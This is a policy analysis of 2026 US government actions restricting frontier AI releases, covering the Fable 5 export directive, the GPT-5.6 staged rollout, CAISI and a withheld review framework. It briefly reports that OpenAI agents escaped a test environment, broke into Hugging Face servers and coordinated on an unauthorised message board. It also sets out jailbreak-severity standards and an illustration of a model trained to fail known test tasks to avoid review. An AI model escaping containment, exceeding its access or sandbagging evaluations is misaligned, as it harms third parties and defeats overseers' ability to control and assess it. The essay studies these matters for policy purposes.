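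A small edit to Anthropic's statement shows that the company had to guess which finding it was defending itself against. In the version that Willison copied that night, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive".

Anthropic later ran comparisons and reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. It says all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for anything in the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter to Lutnick calling the threat overstated.

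Anthropic ran these tests itself while its own product was off the market. CAISI could have settled the matter, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. A few days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

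Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw remains unresolved. Neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions a request to fix it. If officials did ask and Anthropic refused, the directive looks much more reasonable than it does in the company's account.

### Any bypass

The strictest possible standard would let the government stop a model whenever somebody gets past its safeguards. The directive easily meets that standard, but so would a directive against almost any other model, since the Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four chatbots that same spring. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build safeguards without narrow holes, and it warned customers of this when it launched Fable 5.

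A government could confine the rule to models as capable as Mythos 5, which would exempt most of the industry but still stop every frontier model. Anthropic's warning about a general halt is therefore roughly correct for this standard. The warning is an objection to the government's decision only if the government applied this standard, and Sacks and others claimed much more than a bypass alone.

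### A universal bypass

A rule against universal jailbreaks would be easier for developers to comply with. Testers can look for one before launch, and a developer that hears of one knows it has a serious problem. The public facts don't justify the directive under such a rule, since nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30.

However, not finding one is weak evidence if the search was short. UK AISI made its progress in a brief window, and more time might have changed the result. A rule of this kind has to specify how many hours of attack a model must withstand, much as a coverage test has to specify the number of runs.

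A narrow jailbreak can also be dangerous. A technique might work on only one program, but that program could run on half the world's servers, and the model could find a critical flaw in it that nobody knew about. Anthropic accounts for this in the draft severity scale for jailbreaks it published after the relaunch. Assessors can raise a rating when one output is bad enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

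### Added capability

Another approach is to ask what the jailbreak gives attackers that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters around this idea. The filters are meant to stop users from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but to let them find some that those models can, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them.

The directive was unjustified by this standard if Anthropic's comparisons are sound. I would not make a stronger claim, because reproducing the Amazon findings shows only that those particular outputs were not unusual.

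These results do not show the most that the technique could do, because the researchers tried it on certain code and someone else could try it on harder code. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. An official could reasonably worry about what else might get through a small hole in those filters. Anthropic responds that the technique only unlocked requests within a safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. To check this, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

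The standard also changes as other tools and models become available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been grave, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects it. To predict the verdict on its model, a developer must therefore predict what competitors will have released by the time of the review. And if officials compare each new model only with those already on sale, models across the industry could become dangerous in small steps.

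### Demonstrated harm

The most permissive standard would require evidence that someone had used the jailbreak to do damage. The directive does not meet this standard either. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the government has not publicly claimed one.

Few people would want this standard for a cyber capability, since intruders can stay hidden for months and the model had been out for three days. A weaker version is more attractive. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so on June 12 it should still have had every prompt since launch. It could have searched them for the Amazon technique and told the government whether anyone else was using it. The result would have helped officials judge how urgently they had to act, though it would not have settled how dangerous the technique was.

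The public facts support the directive only under the any-bypass standard. The government's own descriptions suggest that officials were thinking of added capability and believed the jailbreak provided it. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about a fact, and with a standard published in advance, both would have known which test to run.

### The case for acting first

Officials rarely have complete evidence about a security threat while there is still time to prevent it. An export attorney at Centre Law Group argues in the firm's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if a jailbreak might give foreigners controlled capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export at once and debate the technical merits later.

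The argument rests on an asymmetry. A government can restore access to a model, as this one did, but it cannot take back a working exploit or the answers that a rival has already used for distillation. Let *p* be the probability that a reported jailbreak is truly dangerous, *L* the expected damage per day if it is and the model stays online, and *c* the daily cost of a shutdown. Suspension is worthwhile as long as

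*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs $20 million a day and a dangerous jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage a day. Suspension then makes sense whenever *p*, the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous, is above 2%. A credible warning from a company that works closely with both Anthropic and the government could easily raise *p* above 2% on a Friday afternoon, before anyone has tested a comparison model. If Anthropic really had refused to act, waiting until after the weekend would have been hard to defend.

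The cost *c* is larger than Anthropic's lost sales, because the directive also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find and patch flaws. More importantly, *p* changes. If comparison tests bring it down to 0.5%, the expected damage falls to $5 million a day, and the official who was right to suspend the model should now restore it. The need for speed is a good reason to suspend a model for the first few days, but a much weaker reason to keep it offline for 18 days, unless the tests went badly or took most of that time. No official has published the dates of the tests or their results.

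The need to act quickly doesn't excuse the lack of detail either. An official who has to act within the hour can still send the company the technical evidence the next morning and limit any classified parts to staff with security clearances.

### The terms of return

Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the technique only unlocked capabilities that other models already had, users lost more than they gained from this change.

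Anthropic also made promises, three of which Spencer Fane lists from Lutnick's June 30 letter: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. In its own, fuller account, Anthropic said it would give government partners earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence before publication, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. It offered computing power and dedicated staff for joint research.

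Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so in the letter, and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments are vague enough that the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic had kept them. For example, they don't specify how quickly Anthropic must report a jailbreak or how severe a jailbreak must be to require a report.

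Several parts of the episode remain unexplained, including why the directive covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and Mythos 5's partners were supposed to have fewer safeguards anyway. The most likely explanation is that officials were separately worried about who those partners were. Semafor reported that officials thought some were too closely linked to China, apparently with a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. This would also explain why the less restricted model came back first, once the government had a list of approved users. But it would mean that the directive was based on two findings, and that Anthropic addressed only one of them in its public defence.

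Officials have also not explained why they singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government planned no similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. This looks like a grudge, though the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the concern about cyber capabilities extended beyond Anthropic.

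It is also unclear whose technical judgement lay behind the letter. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that it rested on an evaluation of the risks and that assessing models was CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. They may have reached that view only after June 12, or someone may have decided that extraordinarily strong safeguards were still not strong enough for this model.

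Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path laid out in the June executive order, S&P Global reported. BIS used those tools on Fable 5 even though Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch.

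## Who approves a release, and on what terms

While Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. Officials asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, without issuing a directive, and it agreed. Because this was only a request, the government did not have to put in writing whose agreement OpenAI needed, and the people involved still disagree about whether anyone approved the release.

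### GPT-5.6 from preview to general release

OpenAI showed the model to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to have a say over each customer.

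Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now handled all models of that calibre this way. Altman had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24, and the source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

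The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Altman had told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz reported. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used softer wording, saying that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, give a third version, also from OpenAI, in which the company sends names and the government gives feedback. These descriptions imply quite different powers, since an official who approves each customer can refuse any of them, while one who is only told the names cannot. The memo is probably the most candid version, because Altman wrote it for employees and not for the government.

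OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. It accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

OpenAI had some reason, by its own standard, to think the caution excessive. It judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI conceded that no threshold can capture every way of using a model. The preview also restricted Luna, the cheapest of the three models,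 perhaps because all three performed better on cyber tasks when they had more time to reason.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions, Mitchell reported. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The next developer would learn more about the government's standard from a list of the changes OpenAI made during those talks than from anything in Executive Order 14409.

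Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the general public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff to expect a couple of weeks. The government probably did not cause the whole delay, because OpenAI had planned for human testers to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the general launch.

### The offices involved

The agencies had until August 1 to produce the federal framework, so in June there was no procedure to follow. But the order had already assigned some role to most of the offices involved.

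- **The Office of the National Cyber Director** was one of the two offices that made the request. Under the order, its head advises on the benchmark, the framework and the designation of models.
- **The Office of Science and Technology Policy** was the other. The order does not name it, but gives a similar consulting role to the president's assistant for science and technology, who normally heads the office.
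- **The Commerce Secretary** spoke to Altman and wanted agencies to sign off. Under the order he advises only on the design, through the director of NIST.
- **CAISI** tested the model. The order does not mention it.
- **The Treasury Secretary** took part in the talks. His department helps to lead the design work but has no part in designating models.

The NSA director is the only official the order empowers to decide anything about a particular model, but these accounts of GPT-5.6 don't mention the director. The agency may well have worked without public notice. Either way, the order gives none of these offices the power to limit a launch.

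The order also contains no stage like the one that began on June 26. Its 30 days of government access come before a model goes to trusted partners. OpenAI's month of previews lasted about as long, although meetings about a model's capabilities are less useful to the government than access to the model. The request then added a second period, with no fixed end, in which only partners could use the model.

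Lutnick's wish for a general sign-off is hard to reconcile with the Fable 5 directive he had issued two weeks earlier, which had no interagency review, according to S&P Global. One department could therefore stop a model alone, but every relevant office had to be satisfied before a comparable model could go on sale. Requiring every office's approval causes delays even when nobody objects. In a hypothetical case where six offices each have a 90% chance of finishing within two weeks, and their delays are independent, the chance that all six finish in time is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A developer could plan for these delays if it knew which offices had to approve a release and how long each had to decide.

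### The two June cases compared

The two measures differed most in their legal force. Lutnick's letter threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, while OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary.

| | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding licence requirement under export-control law | None |
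| Stage | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who was shut out | Foreign persons on paper, all customers in practice | Everyone except about 20 partners at first |
| Reason given | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, after a reported jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Duration | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | 13 days from preview to general release |
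| Exit condition | A licence, or withdrawal of the requirement by letter | None published |

The compulsory measure left the better written record. Anthropic received a letter that cited two legal provisions, and later a second letter that ended the restriction and set out what the company had promised. OpenAI had conversations with officials, which made its experience less damaging but less useful as a precedent, because a third developer could not look up what had satisfied them.

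On June 26, hours after OpenAI announced its preview of GPT-5.6, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. More than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5, compared with about 20 for GPT-5.6, which the administration considered about as capable. This may be because many of the Mythos 5 users were regaining access to a model they had used before. But DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it vetted organisations for Mythos 5 or on what grounds it would admit them.

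### Whether the government approves releases

When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Fox Business reported. Eight days later, a White House official objected to Mitchell's report that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order, which in section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance.

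Lutnick's word was accurate for Fable 5, because Anthropic needed the department's permission to offer the model to foreigners until the department removed that requirement. Section 3(c) did not prevent this, because Lutnick was using export-control law. The official's statement is therefore wrong about what the government had done that summer and what it could do again.

It is correct about the law as it applied to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on June 26 without breaking any published rule. But according to Fortune, the company said it had received a green light from US government leadership, so it evidently believed it had been waiting for one.

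Whether this was approval depends in practice on what OpenAI would have done if the answer had been no, which nobody outside the company can know. When the preview began, Fable 5 was still unavailable because of an order signed by Lutnick, whom Altman had spoken to two days before. OpenAI would have been aware of that precedent without any threat from officials. But it had been talking to the administration about the model since before the Fable 5 directive, and it had its own reasons to test the safeguards with a small group first. It might have accepted a short preview even without Anthropic's example, though probably not one in which the government vetted the customers.

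Roytburg and Nolan quote two critics who liken the result to licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" one without consistent rules. The comparison is fair with regard to the power to delay a release, but OpenAI got less than a licence. It had the goodwill of several officials, whereas a licence holder has a document that binds the agency until the agency revokes it, and can show it to the next official who raises a concern.

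The denial also affects what a company can do when it disagrees. If the government approves nothing, the company has no decision to appeal and can't make the government explain a refusal. The denial also lets officials avoid vouching for a model that may later cause harm. That is a reasonable aim, but they could get the same protection by stating in writing that they do not object to a release and that this does not certify the model as safe.

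### Choosing the first customers

On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was also taking over the choice of early-access partners. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, a similar programme for its own cyber model. Both lists would now need explicit government approval, according to the summary in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. A White House official again replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

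It is unclear how settled this plan was. The Next Web presents the takeover as already done, while the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, retelling the same CNBC report, writes that Gold Eagle could give the White House a decisive role if the government goes ahead. The cautious version seems safer, since the claim about Gold Eagle came from a single unnamed source.

The order offers little support for such a power. Section 2(d) tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, presumably the one that became Gold Eagle, to coordinate vulnerability scanning and patch distribution, but gives it no authority over access to models. Section 3(b) lets developers "collaborate" with the government on selecting trusted partners, but A&O Shearman points out in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the section provides no criteria for the selection.

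There is still a decent case for involving the government. Intelligence agencies may know about a prospective partner's ties to a foreign military when a developer could not discover them, and such a worry seems to have contributed to the action against Mythos 5. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour their largest customers, while a rural water utility may need more help finding flaws.

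A place on the list of approved customers is valuable because a bank that gets a model early can patch its systems and build products before a competitor that has to wait. An official who hands out places without criteria can therefore do favours. OpenAI did not name its first 20 or so customers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, so a company that was left out could not compare itself with those that got in. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

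David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised a different objection, warning that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on the day of the CNBC report and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks's argument is strongest against long restrictions. A two-week preview gives a competitor little time, but a customer list with no end date could keep most customers from a model until a rival had caught up.

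Mitchell reported that the federal framework officials showed to companies in August left it unclear which partners would qualify and whether they could include foreign governments. The review would involve various administration officials instead of a single office. The framework was more specific about security during the 30-day review, when the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log everyone who used them.

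### Turnover at CAISI

CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, changed leaders repeatedly during the year. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Chris Fall, who served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month. He resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run the parent institute, NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent head. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's two senior advisers on AI, also left their posts during the year.

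New officials can apply a written rule far more easily than an understanding their predecessors reached in a meeting. The people who negotiated Anthropic's loosely worded promises in June may have agreed on what the promises meant, but their successors would have to guess or ask Anthropic. A developer that opened talks with CAISI in early April about an August launch would have dealt with three directors, each free to ask for different tests.

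Turnover does not fully explain the inconsistency. Fall appears to have been in office throughout June, and Lutnick certainly was. Within two weeks, and with largely the same people in charge, the administration treated two models it considered similarly capable very differently. Some of the difference was justified, because officials had a report of a jailbreak in one case and apparently not in the other. Still, stable leadership alone would not have been enough for OpenAI to know what to expect.

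CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, or the equivalent, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, this comes to roughly $1 million, or a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, for one kind of test on one family of models. CAISI does not need to repeat everything a developer does, but with so little money, its choice of what to test depends heavily on who is in charge and what worries them at the time.

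The centre has also stopped publishing reports on the models it evaluates, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Those reports informed the public and also showed each new director which tests earlier staff had run and which results they had considered serious.

### Reporting to the White House

Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. The two spoke anonymously, and the article does not name the office.

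Supporters of a closer connection argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, both of which it could use. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers thought highly of the Fable 5 safeguards that other officials found inadequate. If the researchers did hold that view in early June, direct contact with the White House might have brought it to the decision-makers before they sent the letter. A closer connection could also help developers, who would have less reason to wonder whether anyone else would give weight to a good result from CAISI.

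Critics worry that political staff might alter or mute findings, particularly to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists would prefer nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Political influence could also work against a company that had fallen out with the administration, as Anthropic had with the Pentagon. A developer would then have to consider its standing with the White House as well as its test scores.

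No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but outsiders would now struggle to notice if someone had. When the centre published its reports, a developer or UK AISI could compare them with its own results and object to a strange conclusion. Because the reporting line is informal, there is also no document setting out who may edit or overrule a finding. The White House could keep most of the benefits of working closely with CAISI, and answer much of the criticism, by receiving the results at the same time as the developer and not editing the technical text.

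### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Of the four, only Michael belongs to a department with a role in section 3 of the June order. Stan (2026) observed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.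 It can coordinate agencies that hold legal powers, but it has no licensing power of its own.

The members also include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had celebrated the directive against Anthropic, and Sacks as an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He fears that privacy, consumer protection and civil rights will get less attention. For developers, that framing makes officials less likely to explain a decision in public.

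The force might still produce the criteria that developers have asked for. It has 120 days to send Trump a report on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the 120 days had begun by October 16, so the report should be due around mid-February 2027. The reported charter also proposes examining whether to legally require AI companies to notify the government of hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Kupor said in October that the force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

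Trahan objected that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. This matters for predictability because the president can change the force's membership or abolish it at any time. Even if its report recommended excellent release criteria, developers would still need to know whether the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House offices intended to follow them.

So far the force has set deadlines for the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that its members met on December 3 with representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories of a voluntary September accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have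 independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The White House's account of the meeting includes no deadline for the government to name the official who decides on a release.

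## What is kept secret, and whether it needs to be

The federal framework probably names the official who decides on a release, if any document does. Agencies finished it on time in the summer of 2026, but the White House then declined to publish it. Some of the developers' questions may therefore already have answers that most developers have never seen.

### How the White House came to withhold the framework

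Executive Order 14409 set an August 1 deadline for the framework. On August 3, a White House official announced that it was complete but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Axios reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, officials briefed invited companies on the framework at the White House and told them that the administration would not release it but would host a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor.

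Reports differ on which companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, whereas a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were there. There may have been more than one session. Forlini could not establish whether the companies saw a finished text or a draft, so a firm that took notes on August 4 may be relying on wording that officials have since changed.

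The White House has not explained the decision and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Forlini guessed that the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts. The closest thing to an explanation is the official's remark to Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

The official has a point, because the order does not require publication and agencies often withhold unclassified documents. But the official also concedes that the framework is not classified. Section 3(a) of the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", while section 3(b) calls for a "voluntary framework" and does not mention classification. The administration therefore can't cite the order as its reason for withholding the framework.

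Some of the contents reached reporters on the day of the briefing. Axios learned of the definition of a covered model, the security rules described earlier, and a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. The full text does not appear to have leaked, and second-hand summaries leave questions that reading the document would probably settle. For example, Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that uses its newest model to write its software might have to stop for a month, which would be a serious drawback of taking part. If the sources meant government employees, the clause is a routine precaution.

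### The coalition and the lawsuit

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished two days after the letter became public.

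Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, had already sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked each for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for the same records about Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse.

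FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to expedite a request. The National Cyber Director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for records. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply in time, and the science office wanted the request sent another way. On September 1 Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the reviews as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

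The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. It wanted the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases but cites several that judges granted because the records would soon lose their value, including one for census records that was granted before the count closed. The same reasoning applies here, because each new model goes through the review before anyone outside can examine the rules.

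The group's case for faster processing looks stronger than its claim that the agencies had unlawfully failed to produce documents. According to the memorandum, three of the four agencies had until September 4 to respond in full, and the group sued three days before that. An order to expedite would only move the document request ahead of others unless the judge also set a deadline.

The lawsuit could be useful even if the judge lets the government withhold the text, because the government would have to give a reason for the first time. Protect Democracy asked for a Vaughn index, which lists each document an agency is withholding and the legal exemption it relies on. The exemption for classified records should not cover an unclassified framework. The government could try the exemption for internal deliberations, but that is a poor fit for a finished document that officials have shown to several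 companies. Parts of the framework might be exempt as confidential business information.

Neither an official text nor a ruling on the injunction appears to have become public by early December 2026, though news coverage could easily have missed a short procedural order. The administration does publish some of its dealings with AI companies. CNA reported that after the December 3 meeting on the voluntary accord, the White House published the companies' commitments with dates attached.

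### The case for secrecy

The White House has given no reasons for its decision, so anyone who wants to judge it has to reconstruct them. There is a fairly good case for the decision.

Published tests stop working. Once the tasks are online, their solutions drift into training data, sometimes without anyone intending it, and a model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Coverage tests have a further problem, because a developer that hopes to avoid a review wants its model to score low. Suppose that a test has 100 tasks and that a model is covered if it solves 60. (These figures are invented.) A model that can solve 70% of such tasks ought to be covered. If its developer knows 20 of the tasks and trains the model to fail them, its expected score is

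0.7 × 80 = 56,

and it will probably escape. Now take a weaker model that can solve 50%, and suppose the solutions to the same 20 tasks were in its training data. Its expected score is

20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60,

so it is about as likely as not to be covered. Twenty leaked tasks are enough to put the two models in the wrong order.

Test items can also be dangerous. A realistic cyber test might include a working attack on software that water utilities still run, and publishing it would help attackers. A large enough collection of test items would also show them which attack methods the government knows about and which it has missed.

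The threshold could reveal how capable American models are. If the NSA set it just above the score of the best model it had tested, a foreign intelligence service that obtained the test and the threshold could test its own country's models and learn how far behind they were. It would also learn how capable a model has to be before US officials worry about it.

Criteria also age quickly. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete most of the hacking tasks that no model had been able to complete a year earlier. New kinds of failure appear too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. A list of risks drawn up in June would probably not have included this. Officials who publish a list may fear that companies will hold them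 to it when something unlisted happens.

These are good reasons for keeping parts of a review secret, but none applies to the whole review. Protect Democracy accepts this, and told the court that it was asking only for the "procedural and contractual architecture", not for the benchmarks or the thresholds. A review can be divided more finely into the procedure and its deadlines, the categories of risk, the form of the threshold, the test items, and the results for a particular model.

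### Procedure and deadlines

The procedure includes which office receives a model, when the 30 days begin, who may extend them, how the government protects the weights, how it chooses trusted partners, and how a developer can contest a mistake. According to Axios, the framework was supposed to settle the requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A company would want to read these requirements before handing over a model, because it is the company's most valuable asset.

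The arguments for secrecy barely apply to review procedures, such as deadlines and which office receives the models. Knowing a deadline doesn't help anyone train a model to pass the tests, and a foreign government can't learn how well American models hack from the name of an office. Procedures also go out of date more slowly than tests, since a 30-day limit works the same way however capable the models become.

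Developers that were not invited in August would gain the most from publication. Organisations that hope to become trusted partners would also gain, because they could find out whether they qualify and what security they need. The drawbacks would be small. An agency should leave out the secure facility's address and the dates when a particular model is there, because these would help a thief. Officials would also have less freedom to improvise, because a company could point to a missed deadline. They may dislike this limit, but developers are asking for it.

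### Categories of risk

Much of this layer is already public. The order refers to advanced cyber capabilities, and the Commerce Department has announced CAISI's testing priorities. A hostile government would learn little from seeing these categories repeated in the framework, but developers would learn whether the "national security risks" in the leaked definition go beyond hacking, and could prepare the right tests and safeguards.

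Independent evaluators would also benefit from published criteria. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, about six weeks after the attack, and two outside organisations published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators now working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the government tests for it. They may be duplicating the government's work or wrongly assuming that it is already testing for the problem.

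Publishing a list of categories has two possible drawbacks. Developers could see what officials are not looking for, and a careless one might neglect it. In rare cases, a category could itself be sensitive, for instance if the government knew from espionage that a rival was using models in some unexpected way. Officials could put that category in a classified annex and brief cleared staff at the developers it affects.

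To avoid being held to an outdated list, officials could include a category for newly discovered risks in the published criteria and be required to notify a developer in writing when they use it. Secret criteria also become outdated. Within about a week of the August 4 briefing, officials were planning to bring open-weight models into a framework that had just excluded them, and companies that weren't at the briefing learned of both positions from the press. If the criteria had been published in numbered, dated editions, officials could have made the same change just as quickly, and every developer would have known which edition applied.

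### The form of the threshold

A threshold has a form and a number. The form covers the kind of task, the number of runs, the tools and safeguards in use, and whether the government compares a model with a fixed standard or with models already on sale. An agency can publish the form and keep the number secret. Developers could then set up similar tests, and outside experts could object if, say, ten runs were too few. A foreign intelligence service would learn how Americans measure hacking ability but not how much of it they have found. Publishing the form therefore does little harm, although it would make it easier for a developer to build a model that does badly on this type of test and well on others.

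Whether the threshold score needs to be secret is harder to decide. By itself it reveals very little, because a rival that learns the threshold is 60 cannot interpret that number without the test. The score and the test items are dangerous mainly in combination, so keeping the items secret protects most of what the government wants to protect. But developers who can't run the test would not gain much from knowing the threshold either.

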